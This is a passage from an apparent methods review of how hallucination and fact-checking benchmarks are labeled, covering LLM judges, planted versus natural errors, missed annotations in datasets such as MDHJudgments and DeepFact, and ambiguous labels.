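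*Beyond Literal Summarization* (April 2026) shows how much the definition of support can matter. For the study, researchers at Augnito, which makes clinical documentation software, had a language model turn 100 doctor-patient conversations into medical notes, then checked the notes with two versions of an LLM judge. The literal judge had to flag anything the conversation did not state explicitly. The second judge could accept paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, and it had access to medical reference data.

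| Claim in the note | What the conversation contains | Literal judge | Inference-aware judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea without emesis | Some nausea, no vomiting | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Patient takes lisinopril | Patient takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Peptic ulcer disease | Burning stomach pain, daily ibuprofen, a father with ulcers | Hallucinated | Supported |
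| Consider a specialist if symptoms persist | No mention of a specialist | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Family history of colorectal cancer | No mention of it | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

The literal judge flagged 35.2% of claims on average, compared with 9.1% for the inference-aware judge and 10.4% for human annotators. The first two rows show clear mistakes by the literal judge, since "emesis" means vomiting and the two drug names refer to the same medicine. A system trained on these labels would learn to flag ordinary medical terms as errors.

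The other differences are less clear-cut. Seeing a specialist may be sensible advice, but if the doctor never mentioned it, including it in the medical record misstates the doctor's plan. A sample note also changes about fifteen years of smoking to a "15 pack-year history", which assumes the patient smoked a pack a day. A judge told to accept reasonable inferences could easily mark this as correct.

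The comparison used average error rates, and two labelers can each flag about 10% of claims without flagging any of the same ones. The second judge's close match with the human average therefore doesn't show that it was accurate. The second judge also had new instructions and new reference data, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The experiment is good evidence that a literal prompt can greatly inflate an error rate, but weak evidence that the second judge finds the right errors.

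### Missing an inference

Checking some claims requires facts from several passages. To confirm that Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize eight years after her first, a judge may have to find 1903 in one passage and 1911 in another, then subtract. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) lists two such problems among the main errors of a small 1-billion-parameter verifier: failing to combine information across sentences, and requiring explicit evidence for every part of a claim. Both lead the verifier to reject claims that the evidence supports.

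Larger models have trouble too. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues gave models 800 claims from peer reviews, many of which depended on evidence scattered through the reviewed paper. The best model chose the right one of four labels only 44.2% of the time when it had the whole paper, so failed searches can't explain this result.

Poor reasoning may not be the only cause of the errors. The reference label was "not determined" for 359 of the 800 claims, so always giving that answer would have scored 44.9%. Many errors may therefore concern when to label a claim "not determined". Two language models produced the reference labels and a person settled their disagreements, so some of the labels may also be wrong.

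### Sensitivity to the prompt

Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter how readily a judge flags errors. Kim and colleagues tested four versions of a prompt with four models on 150 bibliography entries. Depending on the model, the wording changed the false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, but the ranking of the models barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. A prompt can therefore be good enough for comparing models and still give a badly wrong error rate.

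Verdicts can vary even when the wording stays the same. Pavlíček and colleagues sent the same 293 requests to a judge twice, with settings meant to remove randomness, and 20 verdicts changed. Eleven of them changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but these nearly cancelled out. The number of correct verdicts on each of the three datasets changed by only one, so accuracy did not show how many labels had changed.

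*JudgeSense* (2026) separates the effect of rewording a prompt from variation between repeated runs by comparing a judge's agreement across rewordings with its agreement with itself on the same prompt. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The largest loss, 0.181, was on a task that used an ordered scale, and the next largest was 0.057. This is a reason to prefer a few clearly defined verdicts to a fine scale.

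Commercial models can also change while keeping the same name. In the bibliography test, Claude Opus 4.7's false positive rate rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September, which Kim and colleagues describe as drift in the hosted service. Benchmark builders should save the model's replies as well as the prompt and model name, since a later run may not reproduce the labels.

### Preference for its own answers

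A judge that gives its own answers high scores may write better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing each judge's scores with more trustworthy "gold" judgments of the same answers. It found some self-preference in every type of model it tested, with less in larger models. Rewriting the answers in a common style reduced this bias.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that they or other models had picked from a shared list. Without labels showing which model had made each selection, self-preference disappeared. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. These results support hiding from the judge the name of the model that wrote an answer.

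Both studies measured quality scores, which differ from verdicts on factual claims. A more direct risk for factual labels is that the judge has learned the same falsehood as the model it is checking. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share, so adding more judges may not help.

### How Obeso and colleagues labeled entities

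The labels that Obeso and colleagues used for their probes came from Claude Sonnet 4 with web search. For each answer, a single prompt asked the model to:

1. find people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations, and copy the shortest text that names each one;
2. search the web for evidence about each entity;
3. label it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", with a short explanation.

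The prompt required each entity to be correct in its context as well as real. This helps catch a real date attached to the wrong event, such as 1910 in the Curie answer. The model also sometimes marked a whole phrase when the error was in a relation, such as one about a senator's opposition preventing the ratification of a treaty. Most marked spans were short, with a median of five tokens, so the labels probably still covered relational errors unevenly.

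The prompt told the model to ignore small technicalities and look for clear fabrications, which could lead it to miss minor errors. It also told the model to be skeptical of obscure claims and to choose "Insufficient Information" if it could not confirm them from its own knowledge or from sources. That label counted as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail could be labeled an error in the benchmark.

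The language model judge sometimes labeled text that was not in the answer it was checking. In one case, it reported an error in a claim about an investment in Facebook, but the answer contained no such claim. A program therefore discarded every span that did not match the answer word for word. This removes invented spans, but it can't correct a wrong verdict on text that does appear in the answer.

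### The label audit

Obeso and colleagues checked the remaining labels in three ways. First, a human annotator searched the web and labeled 50 randomly chosen spans without seeing Claude's labels. The annotator and Claude agreed on 42 of them (84%). Because Claude had chosen the spans, this check could not reveal errors that Claude had failed to mark.

The second check used planted errors. A language model rewrote passages from Wikipedia as conversational text, and a language model then added subtle mistakes such as wrong dates, numbers or attributions. The researchers recorded where each mistake was and ran the usual labeling process on 100 passages:

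| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 729 of 904 (80.6%) |
| Planted errors marked as entities but labeled "Supported" | 0 |
| Planted errors never marked | 175 (19.4%) |
| Unchanged entities wrongly flagged | 15.8% |

Whenever Claude marked a span containing a planted error, it gave the right label. It missed 175 planted errors, all because it did not mark them for checking. A second pass looking for unmarked entities might have caught some of these, but better evidence or more accurate verdicts would not have.

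The false positive rate may be the more serious problem. Suppose an answer has 100 marked entities, of which 10 are wrong, and the labeler performs as it did in this test. It flags all 10 and about 14 of the 90 correct ones, so 41% of its "hallucinated" labels are right. If 30 of the entities are wrong, the figure rises to 73%. Obeso and colleagues asked models for answers with many specific details, which probably made the labels more reliable than they would be on ordinary answers.

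For the third check, Claude Opus 4 relabeled 224 of the test answers. The probes' AUC was slightly higher against Opus's labels than against Sonnet's (0.923 vs. 0.910 for the Llama-3.1-8B probe, and 0.941 vs. 0.933 for the Llama-3.3-70B probe). Obeso and colleagues interpret this as strong consistency between the labelers. However, similar AUCs do not show that the two models gave the same labels, and even if they did, both Claude models could have made the same mistakes.

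### How little 50 labels prove

The 84% agreement comes from a small sample, and another 50 spans could easily have given a different figure. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the underlying agreement rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of labels and z is 1.96. With p = 0.84 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 72% to 92%. At the top of that range, the labeler and the human disagree on one label in twelve, and at the bottom on more than one in four. Narrowing the interval to about three percentage points on either side would take around 570 labels.

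The sample gives an even less precise estimate for the wrong entities alone. If 10 of the 50 spans were wrong and Claude caught 8 of them, the interval for its recall would be 49% to 94%. The human may also have been wrong about some of the eight disagreements, or made the same mistake as Claude on spans where they agreed.

The planted-error test is much larger, with 904 errors. If these were independent, the interval for recall would be roughly 78% to 83%, but it would be somewhat wider because each passage contained about nine errors. A larger sample also can't show whether planted errors resemble those models make on their own.

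### Planted and natural errors

Benchmark builders plant errors because natural ones are, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) notes, infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label. Builders also know where each planted error is, so they can calculate recall directly.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Obeso and colleagues started from Wikipedia, so a page stating the true fact almost always existed, and they acknowledge that the test may overestimate performance on natural errors. When a model invents details about an obscure person, the labeler has no such page to find.

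How a benchmark builder produces falsehoods also affects detectors' scores. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) tested detectors that compare the meaning of a question with that of an answer. The detectors picked out the false answer in 88% to 97% of pairs from HaluEval, a widely used benchmark with machine-made errors, but in only 69% to 78% of pairs with falsehoods written by people. New falsehoods that a language model wrote for the same questions were about as hard to detect as the human ones. The high scores on HaluEval therefore seem to reflect how that benchmark was made rather than machine authorship in general.

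Planted errors can also be harder to detect than natural ones. Changing one digit in a date leaves everything around it correct, while a natural fabrication may have several faults, which give a fact-checker more chances to notice it. In the bibliography benchmark, natural fabrications usually failed several checks at once, but entries made by altering a genuine reference rarely did.

There is some evidence that detectors trained on planted errors can also find natural ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on artificial mistakes in peer reviews and tested it on 1,161 real reviews. The detector caught all 20 errors that annotators had found, but its false positive rate was 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, it also flagged about 250 reviews that had none. Because there were only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for recall extends down to 84%.

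Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, group benchmarks by whether their errors are natural, produced under deliberately arranged conditions, or synthetic, and warn against comparing scores directly across these groups. The 80.6% recall was measured on altered Wikipedia passages, and recall on natural errors could be higher or lower. Measuring that would require people to search complete answers for mistakes.

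### Checking a citation against its source

A judge's task is narrower when it is given the relevant document. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula et al., 2026) studied whether citations in long AI-written reports pointed to documents that supported the cited statements. The judge, Llama-3.1-70B, labeled the citations in reports by two smaller Llama models. It did not have to search for evidence or decide whether a statement was true in general.

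Two people independently checked 100 of the judgments, 50 for each model. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.68 compared with 0.71 between the two people. Changing the judge's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, altered fewer than 1.5% of its labels.

This is encouraging, but the sample is again small. For the larger of the two models, kappa between the judge and the people was 0.64, and about 19% of the model's citations were labeled unsupported in the full data. If the share was similar in the sample of 50, the judge and a human disagreed on only five or six citations, and a 95% interval for kappa would run from about 0.35 to 0.9. The judge also belongs to the same model family as the models it checked, so it may misread some sources in the same way.

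### The case for LLM judges

The strongest argument for LLM judges is scale. Obeso and colleagues needed labels for more than 30,000 long answers from five models. Human labels cost $86 per answer for JSFactCheckBench, and at that rate 30,000 answers would cost about $2.6 million. Even at FActScore's $4 per biography, they would cost $120,000. With human labels, a project of this size would probably have to use far fewer answers.

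LLM judges can also be consistent on well-defined tasks. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 short answers, and most of their disagreements involved partial or unclear answers. Short answers with a known reference are much easier to judge than claims that need a web search. Still, *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports similar success with longer text. In a check of 500 atomic facts, its judge was 92% accurate on short answers and 94% on long ones.

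For the peer-review benchmark, two language models labeled claims by reading the discussion between reviewers and authors, and a person settled the models' disagreements. In one of the larger human audits, two people labeled 300 claims, with a kappa of about 0.96 between them, and the benchmark's labels matched their agreed verdicts 90.3% of the time. This result therefore supports combining models and people more than using a model judge alone.

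High agreement with people on one kind of evidence also doesn't guarantee the right label on another. The two models had judged claims from the discussions much as people did. But when they judged the claims from the papers instead, again with a person settling disagreements, the two sets of labels matched on only 175 of 800 claims (22%). Chance alone would give 20%, based on how often each set used each label. What authors concede in a discussion can differ greatly from what their paper supports.

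Human labels also contain errors, because people get tired, overlook details and may accept a plausible statement without looking it up. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), a study of medical answers, found that a GPT-5 judge caught errors that human annotators missed, although it also missed some that they caught.

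## Errors that human annotators miss

Annotators who mark errors in a full answer must decide which statements to check, whereas annotators who receive a list of claims must give a verdict on each one. Benchmarks treat any statement left unmarked as correct, whether or not the annotator checked it. For example, an annotator might look up Marie Curie's birthplace but accept the year 1910 without checking it. The year is then labeled correct, and a detector that flags it appears to have raised a false alarm, even if the year is wrong.

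### What a second reading finds

Researchers who recheck finished annotations usually find many more errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review their own error marks on machine translations. The translators deleted about 10% of their marks and added 30% more for Chinese to English and 41% more for English to German. They mark translation errors regularly, so inexperience doesn't explain what they missed.

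A language model can help find missed errors by suggesting possible errors for people to accept or reject. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tried this on an existing dataset of summaries, with the model told to suggest too many errors rather than too few. The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the dataset had labeled consistent with their sources, 128 contained at least one error. The annotators also dropped 181 examples because they couldn't tell whether a suggestion was right.

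The errors that people overlook are often small. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a revised version of RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents. The revision marks errors in 676 responses that originally had none marked. In one case, the source gives a total of 100 people, but the answer gives "100 passengers and 5 crew".

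Annotators can miss a lot even when most of what they mark is correct. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) found this in a different task, labeling what a sentence reveals about its speaker. Routine human annotation had more than 90% precision for eight of the nine labels, but recall was often around 50%.

Models also miss errors. The translators' first reading found 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems that Riley and colleagues used, which relied on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. In *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in long answers, no model judge found more than 48% of the errors that people found. Factual errors may be easier for models to find than cultural ones, but the result is a reason to take suggestions from both people and models.

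### How Cecil and Freedman looked for missed errors

In September 2026, Cecil and Freedman published MDHJudgments, a dataset designed to find out what annotators miss on a first reading. It contains 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Line breaks divide the answers into 4,377 sections, some of which are only headings.

The first-pass annotators were six AI researchers, six students in medical training and eight medical professionals. They rated each answer as a whole, then judged its sections one by one. The researchers and students had to find at least one source per answer, while the professionals could rely on what they knew.

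At least two annotators judged each of the 1,741 sections that they all agreed contained claims. Their verdicts were unanimous for 1,339 of these sections, but only six of those verdicts were "error". Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 for sections and 0.16 for whole answers.

GPT-5 then judged the sections too. Its prompt said that errors were fairly rare and that it should report one only if it was very confident. Cecil and Freedman combined its reports with the annotators' to decide which sections needed a further review:

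| Reason for review | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 reported an error | 389 |
| Nobody reported an error that the answer's prompt had asked for | 35 |
| Annotators reported an error that GPT-5 missed | 8 |

Researchers call this method pooling. It comes from tests of search engines, where assessors can't read every document for every query, so they judge only those that at least one competing system returned.

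For the review, Cecil and Freedman hired 21 medical experts and 156 fact-checkers. Usually one medical expert and one fact-checker judged each section. The medical experts relied on their own knowledge, while the fact-checkers had to look for a source. Both groups saw the comments that the annotators or GPT-5 had written about the suspected error.

The medical experts found errors in 692 of the 834 sections (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%). These verdicts are far from a perfect standard, because the reviewers rarely agreed on which sections had no errors. Where two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05. At least one of the two found no errors in 24 of these sections, but both found none in only two. The fact-checkers' counts give an alpha of about 0.15.

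### One error in five

An individual first-pass annotator found 21% of the errors as judged by the medical experts' verdicts, and 20% as judged by the fact-checkers' verdicts. The annotators were usually right when they reported an error, with precision of 87% and 75% respectively.

Medical training did not keep annotators from missing errors. Of the errors the medical experts identified, the AI researchers caught 37%, the students 22% and the medical professionals 12%. The comparison is rough because the groups judged different sections. The professionals may have caught fewer because they trusted their memory when the others had to look something up.

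When recall is this low, taking a majority vote lowers it further. If three annotators each find 20% of the errors independently, at least one of them finds 49%, but a majority finds only about 10%. Real annotators are more likely to notice the same obvious errors, so the gap would be smaller. A majority vote suits tasks in which annotators have all examined the same things and make random mistakes about them. When most annotators haven't noticed an error, it should still be considered if one of them has.

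The annotators' ratings of whole answers did not reliably reflect the errors in them. The correlation between an answer's average accuracy rating and its share of sections with errors was −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect match. Most answers with three or more sections and the highest possible rating had an error in at least one section. When every section of a one- or two-section answer had an error, the most common rating was still "fully accurate".

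### From 2% to 90% precision

Cecil and Freedman then scored the same GPT-5 verdicts against three sets of reference labels:

| Reference labels | Sections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous first-pass verdicts only | 1,339 | 2% | 83% |
| First-pass verdicts plus medical experts | 1,730 | 90% | 71% |
| First-pass verdicts plus fact-checkers | 1,688 | 90% | 80% |

GPT-5 looks useless on the first set, where annotators had agreed on an error in only five of the roughly 250 sections in which it reported one. On the other two sets, nine out of ten of its reports are correct.

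The comparison does not isolate the effect of the changed labels, because the sections changed too. The first set leaves out every section on which annotators disagreed, and those sections contain many of the errors. Adding them back would raise GPT-5's precision even if every unanimous verdict stayed the same.

However, the medical experts also upheld most of GPT-5's reports on sections that the annotators had unanimously passed. Across the whole pool, the experts rejected about 62 of its 592 reports. Even if all 62 were on those sections, the experts would have upheld at least 70% of its reports there. The 2% figure is therefore due much more to the first-pass labels than to GPT-5.

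### How far to trust the 90%

GPT-5 helped choose which sections the experts reviewed, so nearly all of its reports got a hearing. A new detector has no such advantage. If it correctly reports an error that nobody put in the pool, the benchmark counts a false alarm. To estimate the effect, Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt and did the same with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives the median of each set of runs:

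| Judge | Precision (medical experts) | Recall (medical experts) | Precision (fact-checkers) | Recall (fact-checkers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-5 run | 90% | 71% | 90% | 80% |
| New GPT-5 runs | 82% | 67% | 81% | 74% |
| New Gemini runs | 83% | 59% | 81% | 65% |

The new GPT-5 runs lost eight or nine points of precision, although the model and the prompt were the same. Some of their extra reports were probably real errors that nobody had reviewed. A very different detector, such as a probe, might report more errors outside the pool and lose more precision. Gemini's lower recall is also hard to interpret, because GPT-5 had supplied many of the known errors.

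Another weakness is that nobody reviewed a random sample of the roughly 1,000 sections that both the annotators and GPT-5 had passed. All of them are labeled correct in the reference data. Any errors in them would lower the original run's recall but not change its precision, because the run reported no errors there. If one in twenty contained an error, GPT-5's recall against the medical experts would fall from 71% to about 65%. Everyone seems to have missed a planted error in 35 sections, which suggests that at least some of the passed sections do contain errors.

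The comments may also have swayed the reviewers. The medical experts saw an error in 65% of cases before considering the comments and in 85% afterwards. The follow-up question asked them to judge the section "assuming the comments are correct", so a convincing but false comment could easily produce a wrong label. If we discard every error that the experts accepted only after considering the comments, and assume that GPT-5's reports lose the same proportion as the rest, its precision drops from 90% to about 69%. Even the experts' first judgments were not entirely independent, since they were told in the instructions that some earlier reviewers had found errors.

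Sometimes a comment clearly helped. One section said that Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis can both cause greasy stools. A medical expert saw nothing wrong until reading GPT-5's comment that ulcerative colitis usually doesn't, because it affects only the colon. The expert then admitted the mistake and called the error major. In another case, an annotator commented that Rocky Mountain spotted fever doesn't cause long-term fatigue in teenagers. A fact-checker agreed after finding a hospital's list of symptoms that didn't include such fatigue, but the medical expert said it was a possible complication.

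Riley and colleagues measured this kind of influence directly by adding false error marks to translations before reviewers checked them. The reviewers left an average of 13% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. Most reviewers left a smaller share than the average for their language pair, but one left 79%. A similar test with false comments would show how many of the errors in MDHJudgments depend on persuasion.

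Reviewers who know they are looking at suspected errors may also be biased towards finding them. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers settled disputes between two models and the labels of an older summary benchmark. They saw the original label and both models' reasons. In 20 of the 41 disputes, one model disagreed with both the other model and the original label. The reviewers chose "hallucinated" in all 20, whichever side had proposed it.

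Finally, the definition of an error became broader during the review. First-pass annotators could pass a section if it was accurate enough to share with a patient, and they didn't have to check citations. In the medical experts' verdicts, invented references and mistakes "too minor to matter" counted as errors. Of the sections in which these experts found errors, 21% had comments about citations and 22% about missing information.

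Some of the errors that annotators missed were things they had not been asked to find, but this can't account for most of the gap. Even if we remove every section with a citation or missing-information comment and assume that all the errors the annotators caught were in the remaining sections, their recall would be only about 37%. In addition, slightly over half of the medical experts' error verdicts were for major errors, which would hinder a patient's actions or understanding.

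GPT-5's true precision is probably below 90%, particularly under a strict definition of a factual error, but none of these problems brings it close to 2%.

### The same test on MedExpert

To see whether other benchmarks have similar gaps, Cecil and Freedman turned to MedExpert. According to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), it contains 540 chatbot answers to 108 questions that clinicians wrote about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Cecil and Freedman selected 124 sections on which GPT-5 disagreed with the benchmark's labels and gave them to medical experts:

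| Disagreement | Sections | Experts found an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reported an error that MedExpert did not mark | 65 | 51 (78%) |
| MedExpert marked an error that GPT-5 did not report | 59 | 32 (54%) |

The 51 confirmed errors vary in importance. One answer wrongly said that patients put their feet in stirrups during amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from the womb through the abdomen. The expert called this error minor. Another answer described bleeding after the procedure as normal, when it is a reason to call a doctor. The expert called this error major.

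The experts upheld 78% of GPT-5's disputed reports, but this figure doesn't measure the share of all errors that MedExpert missed. The original annotators also concentrated on possible harm to patients, so some of the new errors may fall outside their task. But GPT-5 missed 32 errors that the original annotators had found, so replacing the annotators with GPT-5 would have created new gaps in the labels.

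### Experts checking research reports

Experts can miss errors even when they know which sentence to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied the long research reports that AI agents write after searching the web. They recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant fields. Each student wrote six research questions, received reports on them and picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The researchers then selected about 40 claims from each report, favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong.

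The claims included hidden test claims with known answers, and the students had to do well on these to receive full payment. Of the 143 test claims in the main test set, 120 contain planted errors, such as two cited studies with their authors swapped. The other 23 are narrow, true claims with a supporting citation.

Working alone, the students labeled 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Labeling every claim as unsupported would have been 84% accurate. The students caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the true claims they labeled correctly.

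The difficulty for annotators was finding and combining the evidence. In a pilot, a hard claim could take hours to check, and annotators' attention faded as they worked through a long report. They were also slower and made more mistakes when a report was slightly outside their specialty, as when specialists in training language models with reinforcement learning checked reports about retrieval, or retrieval specialists checked reports about reinforcement learning.

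### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues therefore asked the students to review a model's objections to their labels. Their procedure, called audit-then-score, works as follows:

1. Experts give each claim a verdict and a reason, which together form the first version of the benchmark.
2. A model, called the challenger, checks the same claims.
3. Wherever the challenger disagrees with the benchmark, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
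4. An auditor compares the two cases and changes the label if the challenger's evidence is stronger.
5. The revised labels become the next version of the benchmark, and the challenger receives a score against that version.

The students audited three increasingly strong challengers, without knowing how good each one was. Their accuracy on the hidden test claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%. At that point they were catching at least 89% of the planted errors. The reported percentages allow a count of what happened in the first audit:

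| Before the first audit | Test claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Student and challenger both right | 64 | 64 |
| Student wrong, challenger right | 40 | 32 |
| Student right, challenger wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Student and challenger both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The students accepted most of the good objections and rejected most of the bad ones, so they weren't simply copying the model. The main limitation, shown in the last row, is that nothing prompted a correction when the challenger made the same mistake as the student. Better challengers later fixed some of these labels, but an error that every challenger shares would remain after any number of rounds.

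Some of the large improvement from 60.8% to 90.9% may come from taking a second look. Riley and colleagues' translators found many more errors just by rereading their work, and Huang and colleagues had no comparison group that reread its work without a model. Most of the test claims contain planted errors, and the students may have improved less on natural ones. The three audits together took only about a third of the experts' time.

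### Labels that drift towards the challengers

Each audit lets a model challenge the labels that will be used to score it. The auditor sees the evidence that the challenger found, but nobody makes an equally thorough case for the existing label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that, over many rounds, the benchmark could come to reflect the sources and ways of reasoning that challengers tend to use.

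DeepFact-Eval, a fact-checking system developed by the same team as the benchmark, was the challenger in the second and third audits, so it could dispute labels that most competing systems could not. On the finished benchmark, it scored 83.4%, compared with 69.1% for the best competing system, with both running on GPT-4.1. The 14-point lead is probably too large to come from this advantage alone, but the true lead may be smaller.

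Huang and colleagues plan to use mostly AI auditors for future updates, which increases the danger. They will keep testing the labels on hidden claims and bring back human experts once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. They also number each version so researchers can compare detectors on the same labels. These safeguards are sensible, but the hidden claims are mainly planted errors, so testing on them may not reveal a gradual shift in how the benchmark treats natural, disputed claims.

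### Re-examining older benchmarks

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on three older benchmarks and reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the labels. On SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, it disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the benchmark's own evidence did not support its label. For example, SciFact labeled as supported the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The cited study found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but its results for a rare mutation pointed to a higher risk.

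For the other 17 claims, experts compared the model's reasons with SciFact's without knowing which were which. They preferred the model's for four and SciFact's for six, and couldn't decide on seven. On ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists, experts relabeled 30 disputed claims and agreed with the model on 28. They could use language models, which may have led them to repeat the model's mistakes. On Factcheck-Bench, the researchers reviewed 36 disagreements themselves and attributed 32 to doubtful labels or ambiguous claims.

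These reviews are good evidence that the older labels contain errors, but they overestimate the model's accuracy, because reviewing only disagreements can raise the estimate but never lower it. On SciFact, the estimate rose from 84.6% to 94.7%, but nobody rechecked the 159 claims on which the model and the benchmark agreed. If both were wrong on 5% of those claims, the model's accuracy would be about 90%.

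## Disagreement that is not a mistake

The experts who rechecked SciFact and MDHJudgments still disagreed or couldn't decide in some cases. Some of the experts probably made mistakes, but careful annotators can also disagree because a claim has no single correct verdict.

Two annotators can label the claim "Marie Curie was born in Poland" differently without either misreading anything. One marks it supported because Warsaw, where she was born, is in Poland today. The other marks it contradicted because Russia ruled Warsaw when she was born in 1867, and there was no independent Polish state. Each would accept the other's facts. If a benchmark stores only one of these labels, it will penalise a detector that outputs the other.

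### Three causes of a split vote

While testing VeriScore, Song and colleagues looked into why annotators disagreed. Three annotators labeled the same 50 claims as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, using up to ten search results per claim. All three agreed on 41 claims and two agreed on seven. On the other two, each annotator chose a different label.

Three of the nine disputed claims have clearly different causes:

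| Claim | Votes | What the search results contained | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luis Guillermo Rivera has written literary criticism. | 2 inconclusive, 1 supported | A page about another writer, Guillermo Sucre | A slip: one annotator misread the name |
| The disposal of radioactive waste is aimed at ensuring public health. | 2 supported, 1 inconclusive | A US regulation about protecting "the general population" from releases | Missing evidence: no result mentioned public health directly |
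| Traits that can be chosen include eye color, hair color, intelligence, and athletic ability. | 2 supported, 1 inconclusive | A document saying that parents could, in theory, select embryos for such traits | Two readings of "can" |

Each vote was two to one, so the counts don't show why the annotators disagreed. The annotator who dissented on the last claim commented that the sources say these traits could be chosen, not that they can be. Without that comment, this vote would look the same as the one split by the slip over Rivera's name.

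The causes of disagreement also need different remedies. An annotator who has misread a name will usually correct the label after seeing the passage again. A source that states the missing link would settle the claim about radioactive waste. Neither remedy helps with the claim about traits until someone decides what "can" means.

The labeling process may sometimes create the second reading. The annotators split three ways on "Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo, Brazil". Wikipedia describes a Jessica Barboza born in Maracaibo, Venezuela, while a Facebook profile under the same name lists São Paulo as the person's home town. The full answer might have shown which woman the claim was about. Song and colleagues labeled claims without a majority verdict "inconclusive". They later merged that label with "contradicted", so the Barboza claim ended up with the same label as a plain falsehood.

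Annotators also disagree when the evidence can't settle a question. For *FECT* (2025), annotators checked claims about customer-service conversations. They could agree when the messages implied the answer, even if nobody had stated it. They disagreed when they had to make assumptions about a customer's feelings or how two things were related.

Clear guidelines can prevent some of these disputes. Lewis and colleagues gave annotators a separate label for opinions and other subjective content, and the annotators used it for 227 of 888 claims. Agreement before any discussion was high (alpha = 0.83), probably in part because nobody had to label an opinion true or false.

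### Wrong and ambiguous labels in 14 benchmarks

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) searched 14 existing benchmarks for wrong labels and ambiguous items. Each item pairs a statement with a document, and the label records whether the document supports the statement, so the study concerns faithfulness rather than factuality.

Before the search, a language model read the statements without their documents and discarded about 42% as too vague or subjective to check. The share varied greatly between benchmarks. In samples of 100 statements, the model kept 94 from a benchmark called Reveal but only 15 from RAGTruth. Seo and colleagues also dropped statements that closely copied their documents, and balanced the two labels. This left 1,749 items, which they checked as follows:

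1. Four language models gave a verdict on every item. At least one disagreed with the benchmark's label on 40% of them.
2. GPT-4o-mini assessed the models' reasoning in three separate checks, for completeness, logical coherence and faithfulness. Disputes over 344 items passed all three.
3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 items and recorded whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.
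4. The researchers went back over their own disagreements to correct slips.

At step 3, the two researchers had agreed on only 52.4% of the items. They counted a label as wrong only if both of them accepted the model's reasoning and found nothing debatable. Their final results were:

| Finding | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Benchmark label wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
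| Model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous items in a dataset called GrayFacts. The other 1,590, with the wrong labels corrected, became ClearFacts. They also sorted the ambiguous items by their main cause:

| Type of ambiguity | Share of GrayFacts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document omits a person's full name, but the statement gives it. |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company says its tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the statement says that it apologised. |
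| Knowledge | 20.1% | The document lists a phonetic symbol, and the statement mentions the Spanish letter ñ, which has that sound. |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000. |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Many of these items really have only one reading. Anyone can look up the phonetic symbol, and another source would often give the full name. Only the linguistic and numerical cases, about 40% of the total, depend mainly on what the words mean or how exact a number must be. A stated tolerance would settle most of the numerical ones. Ambiguity might therefore be less common in a factuality benchmark whose labelers can search the web. But Seo and colleagues had already discarded the vaguest statements, and they warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks.

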